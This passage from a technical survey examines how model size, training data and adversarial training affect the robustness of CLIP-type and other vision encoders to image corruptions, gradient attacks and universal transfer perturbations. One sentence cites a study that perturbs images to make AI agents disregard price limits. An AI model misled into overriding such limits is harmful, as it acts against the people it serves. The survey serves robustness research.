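- **Random colour changes**: a random shift in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness.
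- **Geometric masks, first version**: a semi-transparent pattern of circles over the image, at four opacities.
- **Geometric masks, second version**: a grid of nested polygons, in seven settings. "3-4-2" means triangles, four to a row and column, each made of two nested outlines.
- **Object cut-outs**: the main object, pasted onto a black background or one of two noise patterns.
- **ImageNet-C**: 19 common corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, at five severities.
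- **ImageNet-R**: 30,000 paintings, sketches, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

Many of these changes are far larger than gradient attacks typically allow. A mask at opacity 128 (out of 255) can change a colour channel by up to 128 brightness levels, which is 64 times the 2 levels allowed by a budget of 2/255.

The score is the attack success rate, so differences in clean accuracy have little effect on it. ImageNet-R has no unaltered originals, so Zimmerli and colleagues estimated its rate from the drop in accuracy relative to ordinary photos of the same classes. They estimated the rate for ImageNet-C in a similar way. On attacks where they could also measure the true rate, such estimates were about 3 points too low on average. The overall score is the mean of the six category averages.

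### The fitted laws

Let $A$ be the overall attack success rate in percent, $D$ the number of training images and $P$ the number of parameters. Fitting each factor separately gives

$$A = 55.53 - 3.16 \log_{10} D \qquad\text{and}\qquad A = 141.18 - 13.39 \log_{10} P$$

Fitting both together gives

$$A = 137.67 - 0.46 \log_{10} D - 12.53 \log_{10} P$$

CLIP ViT-H/14 has 986.1 million parameters, about 6.6 times as many as ViT-B/16, which has 149.6 million. For that increase, the size law predicts a drop of $13.39 \times \log_{10} 6.6$, or about 11 points. The study's two encoders of these sizes, both trained on DFN data, differ by only 7.6 points (30.4% for B/16 and 22.8% for H/14). For an increase from 400 million to 2 billion training images, the data law predicts a change of 2.2 points and the joint fit predicts only 0.3.

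The data effect nearly vanishes in the joint fit because developers usually give larger models more data. Zimmerli and colleagues report a correlation of 0.59 between model size and amount of training data. In their tables, a model with ten times as much training data is on average about 1.65 times as large. In the joint fit, this extra size lowers attack success by 2.7 points and the extra data lowers it by another 0.46. Together, these make up the 3.2-point drop in the data law, which is based on data alone.

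Even so, the joint fit leaves the effect of data uncertain. Zimmerli and colleagues give no error bars, but a regression on the figures in their tables reproduces both coefficients and provides confidence intervals. The 95% interval for the data coefficient runs from about −3.7 to +2.8, so the effect could be as large as the data law implies, zero, or harmful. For parameters, the interval is roughly −22 to −3. Size and data together explain about 29% of the variation between models, and size alone explains almost as much.

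Small changes to the analysis also move the data coefficient a lot:

| Version of the joint fit | Data coefficient | Parameter coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| As published | −0.5 | −13 |
| Counting only the image encoder for CLIP and SigLIP | −1.5 | −12 |
| Without ViT-MAE | +0.9 | −14 |
| Without ImageNet-R | +1.3 | −13 |

The second row corrects an inconsistency in the parameter counts. Zimmerli and colleagues include CLIP's text encoder, which Beaumont puts at 124 million parameters for L/14, so they list that model at 428 million. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so they list its L/14 at 306 million, although the two image encoders are about the same size. They also list SigLIP 2's base model at 375 million parameters and SigLIP's at 203 million. The difference is almost certainly due to a larger text vocabulary, which can't make the image encoder more robust. The refit assumes roughly 93 million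 and 430 million parameters for SigLIP's two sizes of image encoder.

Removing ViT-MAE alone changes the sign of the data coefficient. It is a weak model, with a clean accuracy of 52.3% and the highest attack success rate of any model. About 60% of the slope in the data law comes from ImageNet-R, which tests whether a model recognises, for example, a painted or embroidered fox. Web-scale datasets contain many such pictures and ImageNet contains few, so this part of the trend mostly reflects whether the models saw similar pictures in training.

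Comparisons within one architecture show a larger benefit from more data. For CLIP ViT-B/32, replacing LAION-400M with LAION-2B lowers attack success from 41.9% to 40.2%. For ViT-L/14, replacing MetaCLIP's 400 million pairs with its full 2.5 billion lowers it from 27.1% to 24.3%. Both drops are close to the data law's predictions (2.2 and 2.5 points) and well above the joint fit's (0.3 and 0.4). But the LAION-2B encoder also processed far more samples in training, counting repeats, so its gain may come from longer training rather than more varied data.

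### Parameter count and patch size

The parameter coefficient is much steadier, but the 36 models differ in many other ways. Some pairs within a family allow a closer check:

| Models compared | Drop predicted by the size law | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, S to G | 22.7 | 22.3 |
| BEiT, B/16 to L/16 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| CLIP on DFN-2B, B/16 to L/14 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| CLIP on DFN data, L/14 to H/14 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
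| Supervised ViT, B/32 to L/32 | 7.2 | 1.1 |
| Supervised ViT, L/32 to L/16 | 0.0 | 7.9 |

The law fits the first three pairs very well but fits the supervised vision transformers poorly. These transformers share the same training data and an input resolution of 384 pixels. Among them, having 3.5 times as many parameters barely lowers attack success, while halving the side length of the patches lowers it by 7.9 points and adds almost no parameters.

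Patch size probably distorts the CLIP results too. The three B/32 encoders average 41.6%, while the two B/16 encoders, which have the same number of parameters, average 30.0%. Under a gradient attack at 1/255, the order was reversed. A model that is more robust to masks and blur may therefore be less robust to gradient attacks.

Zimmerli and colleagues write that most CLIP models do worse than the data law predicts from their amount of training data. Their tables show this for only five of the twelve, all ViT-B. The six L/14 encoders and the H/14 do better than predicted. The CLIP average is still about 2.5 points worse than predicted because the B/32 encoders are so much worse.

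Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted separate lines for models trained on web-crawled data and models trained on other data. The slopes are almost identical, but at the same dataset size the attack success rate is about 7 points higher for the web-trained models. They attribute such gaps to data quality. That is plausible for DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million selected images and has the best score in the study. But most of the web-trained models are also the ones that classify zero-shot, which could account for some of the gap.

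### Six training sets for ViT-L/14

The most direct evidence on the effect of training data comes from encoders of the same size. Zimmerli and colleagues compare four CLIP ViT-L/14 encoders in detail and include two more, trained on OpenAI's dataset and DataComp-1B, in their full results. All figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Training data | Pairs | Colour | Masks 1 | Masks 2 | Cut-outs | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Overall |
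|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP | 400M | 10.3 | 53.3 | 37.2 | 23.4 | 28.9 | 9.5 | 27.1 |
| OpenAI's set | 400M | 9.6 | 51.9 | 38.9 | 22.6 | 24.8 | 11.0 | 26.5 |
| MetaCLIP, full | 2.5B | 9.3 | 46.7 | 35.3 | 21.3 | 24.9 | 8.3 | 24.3 |
| DFN-2B | 2.0B | 6.5 | 50.4 | 37.9 | 18.6 | 22.0 | 9.0 | 24.0 |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4B | 7.5 | 48.0 | 35.8 | 18.0 | 21.7 | 7.8 | 23.1 |
| LAION-2B and COYO-700M (EVA02) | 2.0B | 6.5 | 37.8 | 29.7 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 6.3 | 18.5 |

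The two encoders trained on 400 million pairs come last, but among the rest, more data doesn't mean a better score. DataComp-1B is the third-smallest dataset and gives the second-best result, which fits the view that careful filtering can make up for having less data.

EVA02, a version of EVA-CLIP, is clearly the best. Zimmerli and colleagues credit its mixture of data sources and treat the four architectures as identical, but EVA-CLIP also differs from CLIP in its internal layers and its pretraining. Pretraining on partly hidden images could easily help with masks, where EVA02's lead is largest. At the B/16 size, however, EVA02 uses the same data mixture as the larger L/14 version and beats the DFN encoder by less than a point overall (29.7% against 30.4%). If either the mixture or the pretraining were the main cause, the smaller encoder should have a larger lead, so the lead at L/14 has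 no good explanation yet.

### Average case and worst case

None of the 24 changes depends on the model being tested. The same masks cover the same images for every model, and the random colour shifts come from a fixed range. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced ImageNet-C, calls performance on changes like these average-case performance and contrasts it with worst-case performance on perturbations tailored to the classifier.

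A precise version of the distinction appears in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). Let $E$ be the set of all images that the model gets wrong, $q$ a distribution of corrupted images and $p$ the distribution of ordinary ones. Then

$$\text{corruption robustness} = P_{x\sim q}[x \notin E], \qquad \text{adversarial robustness} = P_{x\sim p}[d(x,E) > \varepsilon]$$

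where $d(x,E)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest error. The first quantity depends on how much of the corrupted distribution the errors fill, and the second on how close the nearest one is. For a correctly labelled image, $d(x,E)$ is the flip distance.

Adversarial robustness and robustness to random noise are linked, but loosely, because the effects of random noise mostly cancel out. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near an image and lies at Euclidean distance $d$ from it, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every channel value makes the model err with probability $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$.

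Cutting this error rate tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, moves the boundary only a third further away, from 2.33σ to 3.09σ. Scale could therefore greatly reduce errors on noisy images while hardly changing the outcome of a gradient attack.

Real boundaries aren't flat, but *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) shows that classifiers withstand random noise much better than worst-case noise as long as the boundary isn't too curved. Its bounds also cover an intermediate case, where the attacker picks the worst perturbation within a limited number of dimensions. A hue shift has only one dimension, so even an attacker who chose the worst hue for each image would have far less freedom than one who could adjust every pixel.

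The mask results give some idea of what happens to the benefit of scale as the changes get harsher. These are attack success rates for three CLIP encoders trained on DFN data:

| Mask | B/16 | L/14 | H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, opacity 50 | 18.3% | 15.0% | 11.8% |
| Circles, opacity 140 | 86.6% | 87.7% | 86.8% |
| Polygons 3-4-2, opacity 64 | 18.3% | 11.2% | 8.9% |
| Polygons 3-7-2, opacity 128 | 64.8% | 47.5% | 52.6% |
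| Polygons 6-7-2, opacity 128 | 78.9% | 79.0% | 87.4% |

H/14 is the most robust of the three under the light masks but the least robust under the densest polygons, even though it had the most training data. If an attacker chose the most harmful of the 24 changes for each encoder, the success rates would be 86.6%, 87.7% and 87.4%, showing no benefit from size. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that DFN's filter removes pictures of partly hidden objects, which would explain why these encoders do poorly under heavy masks.

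DINOv2 is an exception. The attack success rate under the densest polygons falls from 90.1% for its smallest encoder to 18.3% for its largest, so for some models, scale improves robustness even to the harshest masks.

Training on masked images can improve accuracy as much as using a bigger model. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet50 for three epochs with light triangle masks on half of its training images, then tested it on ten easily distinguished classes under the densest polygons at opacity 128. It labelled 87.2% of the images correctly, up from 26.2% for the original ResNet50. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 69.1%, the base-sized DINOv2 86.5% and six human volunteers 93.3%. The improvement carried over to masks with new shapes, sizes and opacities, but much less well to new colours.

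### The best-ranked family under a gradient attack

Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no gradient-based attacks, and call for future work to check whether the trends hold under them. In *Robustness Tokens*, Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) had already tested DINOv2, the family with the lowest attack success rates, with a gradient-based attack on ImageNet. They used 30 steps of PGD at 8/255 and also kept the root-mean-square change below about 2.6/255.

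| DINOv2 encoder | Parameters | Attack success, no gradients | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 23M | 32.6% | 80.0% | 0.0% |
| B | 87M | 22.1% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| L | 306M | 12.6% | 85.5% | 0.3% |
| G | 1.14B | 10.3% | 85.2% | 0.3% |

Image changes that use no gradients fool the largest encoder on about a tenth of the images it gets right, while PGD fools it on more than 99%. A second set of DINOv2 encoders, with a small addition to the architecture, scores 0.0%, 0.1%, 0.6% and 0.9% under PGD, from smallest to largest. Scores rise slightly with size in both sets, possibly because the larger encoders have slightly longer flip distances, or the attack may have needed more steps.

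In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) added a classifier to the smallest DINOv2 model, which then labelled 94.9% of Pascal VOC photos correctly. Accuracy stayed above 94% when they blurred the photos, compressed them or removed the colour, but a gradient-based attack (50 steps of PGD at 3/255) reduced it to 0.0%.

In *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026), applying a stronger blur after the PGD attack brought accuracy back from 0.0% to 88.6%. This shows that the perturbation depends on a precise pattern of pixels that ordinary image damage destroys. It doesn't make blurring a dependable defence, because the attacker had not allowed for the blur.

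The smaller DINOv2 encoders are also an imperfect test of size, because their developers trained them to imitate the giant one. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) reports this detail and independently finds the same average-case trend. From the S model to the L model, accuracy on ImageNet-R rises from 53.4% to 74.6%, and the error score on ImageNet-C falls from 54.3 to 31.4.

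With a defence added to DINOv2, the effect of model size depends on the task and the attack. Pulfer and colleagues added ten learned "robustness tokens" to each encoder's input and kept them secret from the attacker. With these tokens, accuracy under PGD rose with model size, from 31.9% for S to 63.1% for G. But the attacker computed the perturbations on the encoder without the tokens, so this was closer to a transfer attack than a full white-box test.

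*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports the opposite order for a defended system that detects defects in manufactured objects. Under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, the system's detection score was 76.2 with the S encoder, 68.0 with B and 69.8 with L (guessing would score 50). The study suggests that deeper networks amplify small changes in the input. Earlier work also found the S encoder strongest at this task on clean images, so robustness can explain only part of its lead.

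## One perturbation tested on nine encoders

White-box attacks fool every ordinary encoder at standard budgets, but because they compute a new perturbation for each image on each encoder, they can't show whether two encoders fail in the same way. If encoders share weaknesses, an attacker can compute a perturbation on public encoders and use it against a private one. If scale removes the weaknesses that small encoders have, these transfer attacks should fail more often on large encoders.

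A universal perturbation is a single pattern of pixel changes that an attacker adds to every image. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed such patterns on pools of public CLIP-type encoders, optimizing each pattern to move the image vectors as far as possible from their original directions. They then added each pattern, unchanged, to images from other datasets and tested encoders outside the pool. They count over 4,000 CLIP models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so there are many encoders available for such pools.

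The pattern could change each channel value by up to 12/255, which is three to six times the budgets in most of the white-box tests above. Huang and colleagues measured success as the relative fall in accuracy. This is nearly the same as the attack success rate used earlier, but slightly lower if the pattern happens to correct some mistakes.

### The victims and their relatives

The nine victim encoders differ more than a hundredfold in size and cover most of the training recipes discussed so far. None is in a pool, but the pools contain models related to each one.

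| Victim | Weights in image encoder | Training data | Closest relatives in the largest pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 38M | OpenAI's set | Two ResNet-50s trained on small public sets |
| ResNet-101 | 56M | OpenAI's set | A ResNet-101 trained on a small public set |
| ViT-B/32 | 88M | OpenAI's set | Seven B/32 encoders trained on other web data |
| ViT-B/16 | 86M | OpenAI's set | Nine B/16 encoders trained on other web data |
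| ViT-L/14 | 304M | OpenAI's set | Ten L/14 encoders trained on other web data |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 93M | WebLI | A larger SigLIP encoder trained on WebLI |
| CLIPA ViT-H/14 | 632M | DataComp-1B | CLIPA L/14 and bigG/14, same data |
| MetaCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | 1.84B | MetaCLIP, full | MetaCLIP B/32, B/16, L/14 and H/14, same data |
| EVA-CLIP E/14 | 4.4B | LAION-2B | EVA-CLIP E/14-plus, same data |

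The pool includes encoders trained with the same recipe and data as the largest victims. It also includes encoders with the same architecture as OpenAI's, but none trained on OpenAI's data. If a large victim were easy to fool, its similarity to encoders in the pool could be the reason, and this would hide any resistance that came from size.

### Success with pools of 16, 32 and 64

These are success rates averaged over the nine victim encoders. The last column is for retrieving the right caption for a COCO photo.

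| Encoders in pool | ImageNet | Stanford Cars | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Average of eight datasets | Caption retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2% | 26.3% | 19.2% | 72.7% | 88.3% | 48.4% | 42.3% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 52.1% | 46.8% | 86.6% | 97.5% | 69.2% | 63.7% |
| 32 | 62.8% | 60.0% | 50.4% | 86.9% | 97.6% | 73.6% | 70.1% |
| 64 | 63.4% | 64.6% | 57.1% | 87.6% | 97.8% | 75.6% | 71.8% |

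So the weaknesses of ordinary encoders overlap considerably. A single pattern, computed without access to any of the encoders it was tested on, removes nearly two thirds of their ImageNet accuracy on average. Some of these weaknesses aren't specific to CLIP. An older universal perturbation, computed on three convolutional ImageNet classifiers, reached 30.9% on ImageNet, about as much as the pattern computed on a single CLIP-type encoder.

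Each doubling of the pool from one encoder to 16 added about 5 points to the eight-dataset average. The next doubling added 4.4 and the last one 2.0. Some of the slowdown is a ceiling effect. An encoder that labels every CIFAR-10 image "ship" still gets 10% of them right, so if its clean accuracy is 90%, the success rate will be about 89%. OpenAI's L/14 came close to this: with the pattern added, it labelled 87.6% of CIFAR-10 images "ship" and 99.2% of CIFAR-100 images "ray". But the success rate on ImageNet is far from any ceiling, and the last doubling added only 0.6 points there.

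*Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also finds that, for ImageNet-type classifiers, transfer success rises with the number of source models. With few source models, its results varied a lot depending on which ones the attack used. The X-Transfer comparison has the same problem, because its pools differ in the kinds of encoders they contain as well as the number. The pool of 32 adds mainly base and large vision transformers, and the pool of 64 adds H/14 and bigG/14 encoders.

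The pool of 64 also adds the closest relatives of the three largest victims. If these relatives had made the three much easier to fool, the average should have risen sharply. An average rise of 0.6 points over nine victims equals 1.8 points for each of the three if the other six stayed the same. Over all eight datasets, the same calculation gives 6 points each. Adding close relatives to an already varied pool therefore seems to have had a modest effect, unless the pattern became less effective on the other six victims. The smaller pools already contained some relatives, though, including an EVA-CLIP L/14 and a CLIPA L/14.

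Huang and colleagues report a steeper rise for two other kinds of perturbation, but it is hard to interpret because they also loosened the penalty that keeps the perturbations small. For adversarial patches, which may change part of the image without limit, average success rose from 49.9% with 16 encoders to 55.9% with 32 and 96.0% with 64. They set the patch penalty three times lower for the largest pool than for the smallest, so the final jump may come from a bigger patch. For perturbations limited by Euclidean length, success rose from 74.0% to 89.7%.

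### Do larger or better-trained victims resist more?

Huang and colleagues show the rates for individual victims in bar charts, but their tables give only the average over all nine. An average of 63% on ImageNet could mean that every victim lost 63% of its accuracy, or that five small victims lost 90% and four large ones lost 30%. The charts show that X-Transfer beat every earlier method on each of the nine.

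When the average is close to 100%, every victim must have lost most of its accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the average is 97.8% with the pool of 64, so even if eight victims had lost all their accuracy, the ninth must have lost about 80% of its accuracy. No encoder in the test, including the one with 4.4 billion weights, came close to resisting the pattern on that dataset. The patch from the same pool averaged 99.9% on ImageNet, so every victim lost about 99% of its accuracy or more. Size gave no useful protection in either case, although smaller differences could still exist on ImageNet at 12/255.

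Huang and colleagues believe that larger encoders trained on more data are harder to fool, but their evidence is indirect. While computing the pattern, their method concentrates on the encoders in the pool that the pattern currently affects least. ViT-H/14 encoders trained on MetaCLIP or DFN data were among the most frequently chosen, while plain L/14 encoders, though much more common in the pool, made up only two of the top ten. This suggests that the H/14 encoders resisted the pattern for longer. However, the method measures resistance by the cosine similarity between an image's vectors with and without the pattern, and similarity scores are as unreliable for ranking encoders here as they were for SigLIP and CLIP.

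*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests several earlier attacks on image-text retrieval and reports separate results for each of the five OpenAI architectures. Each row below shows one attack. ALBEF and TCL are image-text models outside the CLIP family. Brackets mark white-box results. The figures are for one direction of retrieval, and the encoders rank almost identically in the other.

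| Perturbation computed on | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 56.8% | 52.5% | 22.6% | (88.5%) | 20.9% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | (92.3%) | 68.5% | 40.3% | 31.2% | 30.1% |
| ALBEF | 18.1% | 11.4% | 16.7% | 7.0% | 8.1% |
| TCL | 18.1% | 11.0% | 16.1% | 7.9% | 9.2% |

L/14 resists the perturbation better than B/32 in every row, but no better than B/16, which has less than a third as many weights. Under white-box PGD at 1/255, B/16 was the easiest of the three to fool. The order here is closer to the one under masks, blur and other changes made without gradients, where B/16 also did much better than B/32. This may be because a pattern that has to work on every image can't exploit the precise sensitivities of one encoder to one photo, so it probably acts more like ordinary image damage. The nearly identical rows for ALBEF and TCL also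 fit this explanation.

The X-Transfer patterns also have visible content. Many look like buildings with scraps of text, and language models described landscape photos altered with them as book or album covers. Zimmerli and colleagues' finding that larger models are more robust to light masks might therefore partly carry over to universal perturbations.

The image encoder's size explains even less when the attack targets a whole vision-language model. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA both use OpenAI's L/14, but Huang and colleagues' pattern from the largest pool lowered OpenFlamingo's COCO caption score by 53.3% and LLaVA's by 29.6%. BLIP-2's score fell by 64.1% and MiniGPT-4's by 28.6%, although they share a billion-weight EVA-CLIP encoder.

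### Between CLIP, SigLIP and other families

Similarity between the source and the victim often affects how well a perturbation transfers, though not in a simple way. In the table above, the perturbation from B/16 worked far better on the ResNets than on B/32, another vision transformer trained on the same data. Huang and colleagues found the same asymmetry. Perturbations from vision transformers transferred to convolutional networks, but those from ResNets did poorly on transformers. ResNets seem to be easy to attack in general. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models* (2025) reports that perturbations transfer better from a CLIP transformer to a CLIP convolutional network than to ALBEF or TCL. This could be because the two CLIP models are similar, or just because the convolutional network is weak.

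*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) offers the most direct recent comparison of CLIP with SigLIP. It perturbs images to make AI agents disregard price limits. In a preliminary test, the attack had approximate success rates of 82% against CLIP L/14, the reference encoder, 52% against EVA-CLIP-8B, 45% against SigLIP-SO400M and 39% against InternViT-6B, another large image encoder. All three alternatives are larger than L/14 and were fooled less often. But EVA-CLIP-8B was fooled more often than the SigLIP encoder despite having roughly 20 times as many weights, so differences from CLIP's training recipe fit these four results better than size does.

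The perturbation may transfer less well to SigLIP because SigLIP and CLIP rely on different parts of an image. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) marked the 20% of patches that mattered most to each encoder. For each pair of encoders, they then divided the number of patches marked for both by the number marked for either. Two random selections would score about 0.11, and SigLIP scored close to that, with 0.16 for CLIP's large encoder and 0.10 for CLIP's base encoder. But low overlap on this measure evidently doesn't rule out transfer, because CLIP's large encoder and LLaVA, which is built on such an encoder, also scored only 0.11, and attacks on CLIP are known to transfer to LLaVA.

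The success of a transferred perturbation depends as much on the encoder it was computed on (the source) as on the encoder it attacks (the victim). *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tests universal patches on infrared images. Patches computed on OpenAI's L/14 had an average success rate of 31% to 51% across four victims, depending on the dataset, while patches from MetaCLIP's L/14, which has the same architecture, averaged only 13% to 28%. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) studies perturbations that change which image regions seem to explain CLIP's answer. Those computed on B/32 transferred best to other encoders, and those computed on L/14 transferred worst.

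### Failed transfer and robustness

A low success rate can mean that the victim encoder is robust or that the perturbation was made for a different encoder. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) constructs almost empty images that an encoder matches to a chosen target. Images made for CLIP B/16 fooled that encoder 93.9% of the time, while images made for CLIP B/32 fooled B/16 only 0.4% of the time. The second figure alone would make B/16 seem almost immune to the attack.

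Adversarially fine-tuned encoders raise the same difficulty. Huang and colleagues tested X-Transfer on two of them, both trained at 2/255. The pattern at 12/255 cut ImageNet accuracy by only 5.9% for the FARE encoder and 3.0% for the TeCoA encoder, compared with an average of 63.4% for ordinary encoders. Fine-tuning clearly protects against this pattern, but a white-box attack at 2/255 cut the accuracy of Schlarmann and colleagues' FARE-tuned L/14 by 38%. The universal patch, a kind of change the two encoders had not been trained on, cut accuracy by 99.9% for both of them.

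Perturbations from ordinary encoders are also a poor test of robust encoders because the two groups have different weaknesses. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), attacks computed at 4/255 on a question-answering system with an ordinary CLIP encoder succeeded 35.0% of the time on that system, but only 0.0% to 0.6% of the time on versions with FARE, TeCoA or a third fine-tuned encoder. Attacks computed on one fine-tuned encoder transferred more easily to the others. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds strong transfer within families of adversarially trained encoders and limited transfer between families. A fair transfer test of a robust encoder would need other robust encoders in the pool, but X-Transfer's pools contain none.

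## Adversarial training from the start on web-scale data

The adversarially fine-tuned encoders covered so far were typically fine-tuned on a few million attacked images, after ordinary training on far more images. With so little adversarial training, ViT-H/14 ended up no more robust than ViT-L/14. Extra size may stop helping beyond ViT-L/14, or the larger encoder may need more attacked images to benefit from its size. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and their collaborators have tested adversarial training at a larger scale twice, with AdvXL in 2024 and ΔCLIP in 2025. Both methods attack the image encoder throughout its training on more than a billion web images.

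### How AdvXL makes the attacks affordable

With $K$ steps of PGD, adversarial training sends each image through the encoder $K+1$ times instead of once. The computation for a whole run is roughly

$$C \approx n \times p \times (K+1) \times w$$

where $n$ is the number of samples seen, $p$ the number of patches per image and $w$ the number of weights in the image encoder. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, kept $p$ and $K$ small for most of the run. In AdvXL's first stage, images are usually 112 pixels wide and the attack takes one step. A much shorter second stage uses 224 pixels and three steps. For ViT-L/16, a first-stage image has 49 patches instead of 196 and needs two passes instead of four, so it costs an eighth as much. (The formula is crude, but it reproduces the compute figures that Wang and colleagues published to within about 5%.)

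They tested these shortcuts on a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet and measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD at 4/255. Shrinking the first-stage images lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Hiding a random three quarters of the patches saves the same amount of computation but lowered it to 46.5%. Using one, two or three attack steps in the first stage made almost no difference (52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5%). Without the second stage, the encoder reached only 39.3%.

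Web images have captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL trains on them with CLIP's contrastive loss and a frozen text encoder from an ordinary CLIPA model. It also trains on ImageNet, so its ImageNet scores below aren't zero-shot.

### What size, data and training length add

Wang and colleagues changed the three factors partly one at a time. All the figures below are for ImageNet under 20-step PGD.

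| Encoder | Training data besides ImageNet | First-stage samples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 256M | 73.4% | 53.0% | 72% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 256M | 75.0% | 55.0% | 73% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 256M | 76.7% | 54.8% | 71% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256M | 75.8% | 56.1% | 74% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789M | 77.2% | 58.3% | 76% |
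| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789M | 79.0% | 60.5% | 77% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56B | 80.5% | 62.2% | 77% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12B | 83.3% | 68.2% | 82% |

Larger encoders are more robust here, but only with enough data. With ImageNet alone, L/16 beats B/16 by 2.0 points, and H/14 is 0.2 points behind L/16. With the addition of ImageNet-21K, a larger labelled set of about 13 million images, H/14 leads L/16 by 2.2 points, although H/14 also has smaller patches and was trained on smaller images (84 pixels wide) in the first stage.

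The L/16 results show the effects of data and training length separately. Adding ImageNet-21K without increasing the number of samples adds 1.1 points, and tripling the first-stage samples adds another 2.2. Wang and colleagues also trained L/16 for longer on ImageNet alone, but the gains diminished, so longer training seems to need more varied images.

Robust accuracy improves most when model size and training data increase together. It rises by 13 points between L/16 trained on ImageNet alone and H/14 trained on DataComp-1B, though the larger model accounts for only about two of those points. Replacing ImageNet-21K with DataComp-1B and training on 6.5 times as many first-stage samples raises H/14 by 7.7 points. Some of the gain from DataComp-1B may be specific to this test, because the dataset's filter selected images that resemble ImageNet.

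Wang and colleagues then trained ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14 with the same data, number of samples and resolutions, finishing at 336 pixels. Under the full AutoAttack at 4/255, H/14 reaches 69.8% accuracy and g/14 71.0%. Both have a clean accuracy of 83.9%. The larger encoder therefore classifies 60 more of the 5,000 test images correctly under attack and uses 60% more computation.

That gain is small, but it reverses the earlier FARE result, in which g/14 trailed H/14 by more than six points. Since the g/14 architecture can become very robust, its deficit after FARE more likely came from the short fine-tuning run or the smaller batches than from its size.

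The g/14 result beat the previous best on ImageNet by 11.4 points, with about 16 times the computation. It also beat the best earlier results under two kinds of perturbation that were absent from its training:

- For ℓ2 perturbations, which limit the Euclidean length of the change (here to 2), robust accuracy rose by 14.2 points to 70.4%.
- For ℓ1 perturbations, which limit the sum of all the changes (here to 75), it rose by 12.9 points to 46.7%.

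The ℓ1 budget would allow an attacker to turn 25 pixels from black to white without changing the rest of the image. This is very different from the faint pattern across the whole image that AdvXL trains against, so the encoder's robustness extends beyond the kind of attack it was trained on.

Scale also changed which architecture did best. When trained on ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B/16 by 1.2 points, in line with its good results after FARE. With LAION-400M added, ViT-L/16 beat ConvNeXt-L by 3.7 points, but ViT-L/16 also has about 50% more weights.

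### ΔCLIP's objective and training stages

ΔCLIP omits the training on ImageNet, so it remains a zero-shot classifier. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, attack CLIP's own training task. For a batch of $N$ images $x_i$ with captions $t_i$, let $s_{ij} = \cos(\phi(x_i+\delta_i), \psi(t_j))$ be the similarity of perturbed image $i$ to caption $j$. Up to a constant factor, the objective is

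$$\min_{\phi}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{a s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{a s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{a s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{a s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The training loss is CLIP's ordinary loss, computed on perturbed images. PGD perturbs each image to move its vector away from its own caption and towards the other captions in the batch. Each update then trains the image encoder to match the perturbed images to their own captions.

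TeCoA's attack on ImageNet always pushes an image towards one of the same 1,000 class descriptions. In ΔCLIP, the wrong texts change with every batch and can cover anything that appears in web captions. The text encoder was trained normally on unattacked images and stays frozen.

Half of the captions are the original web texts, and half are machine-written descriptions of the same images, which are usually more detailed. ΔCLIP also has a captioning loss, borrowed from CoCa, which trains the model to write the caption word by word. Wang and colleagues say this loss improved clean and robust accuracy in early experiments, but they give no figures.

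Training has three stages. The last column estimates each stage's share of the computation from the formula above.

| Stage | Image width | Patches | PGD steps | Training budget | Samples | Share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 pixels | 64 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12B | 52% |
| 2 | 224 pixels | 256 | 3 | 4/255 | 512M | 28% |
| 3 | 336 pixels | 576 | 4 | 8/255 | 128M | 20% |

### What adversarial pretraining costs

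The ΔCLIP-H/14 run took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a cluster of 256 Google chips, or roughly 43,000 chip-hours. The formula puts this in proportion to other runs:

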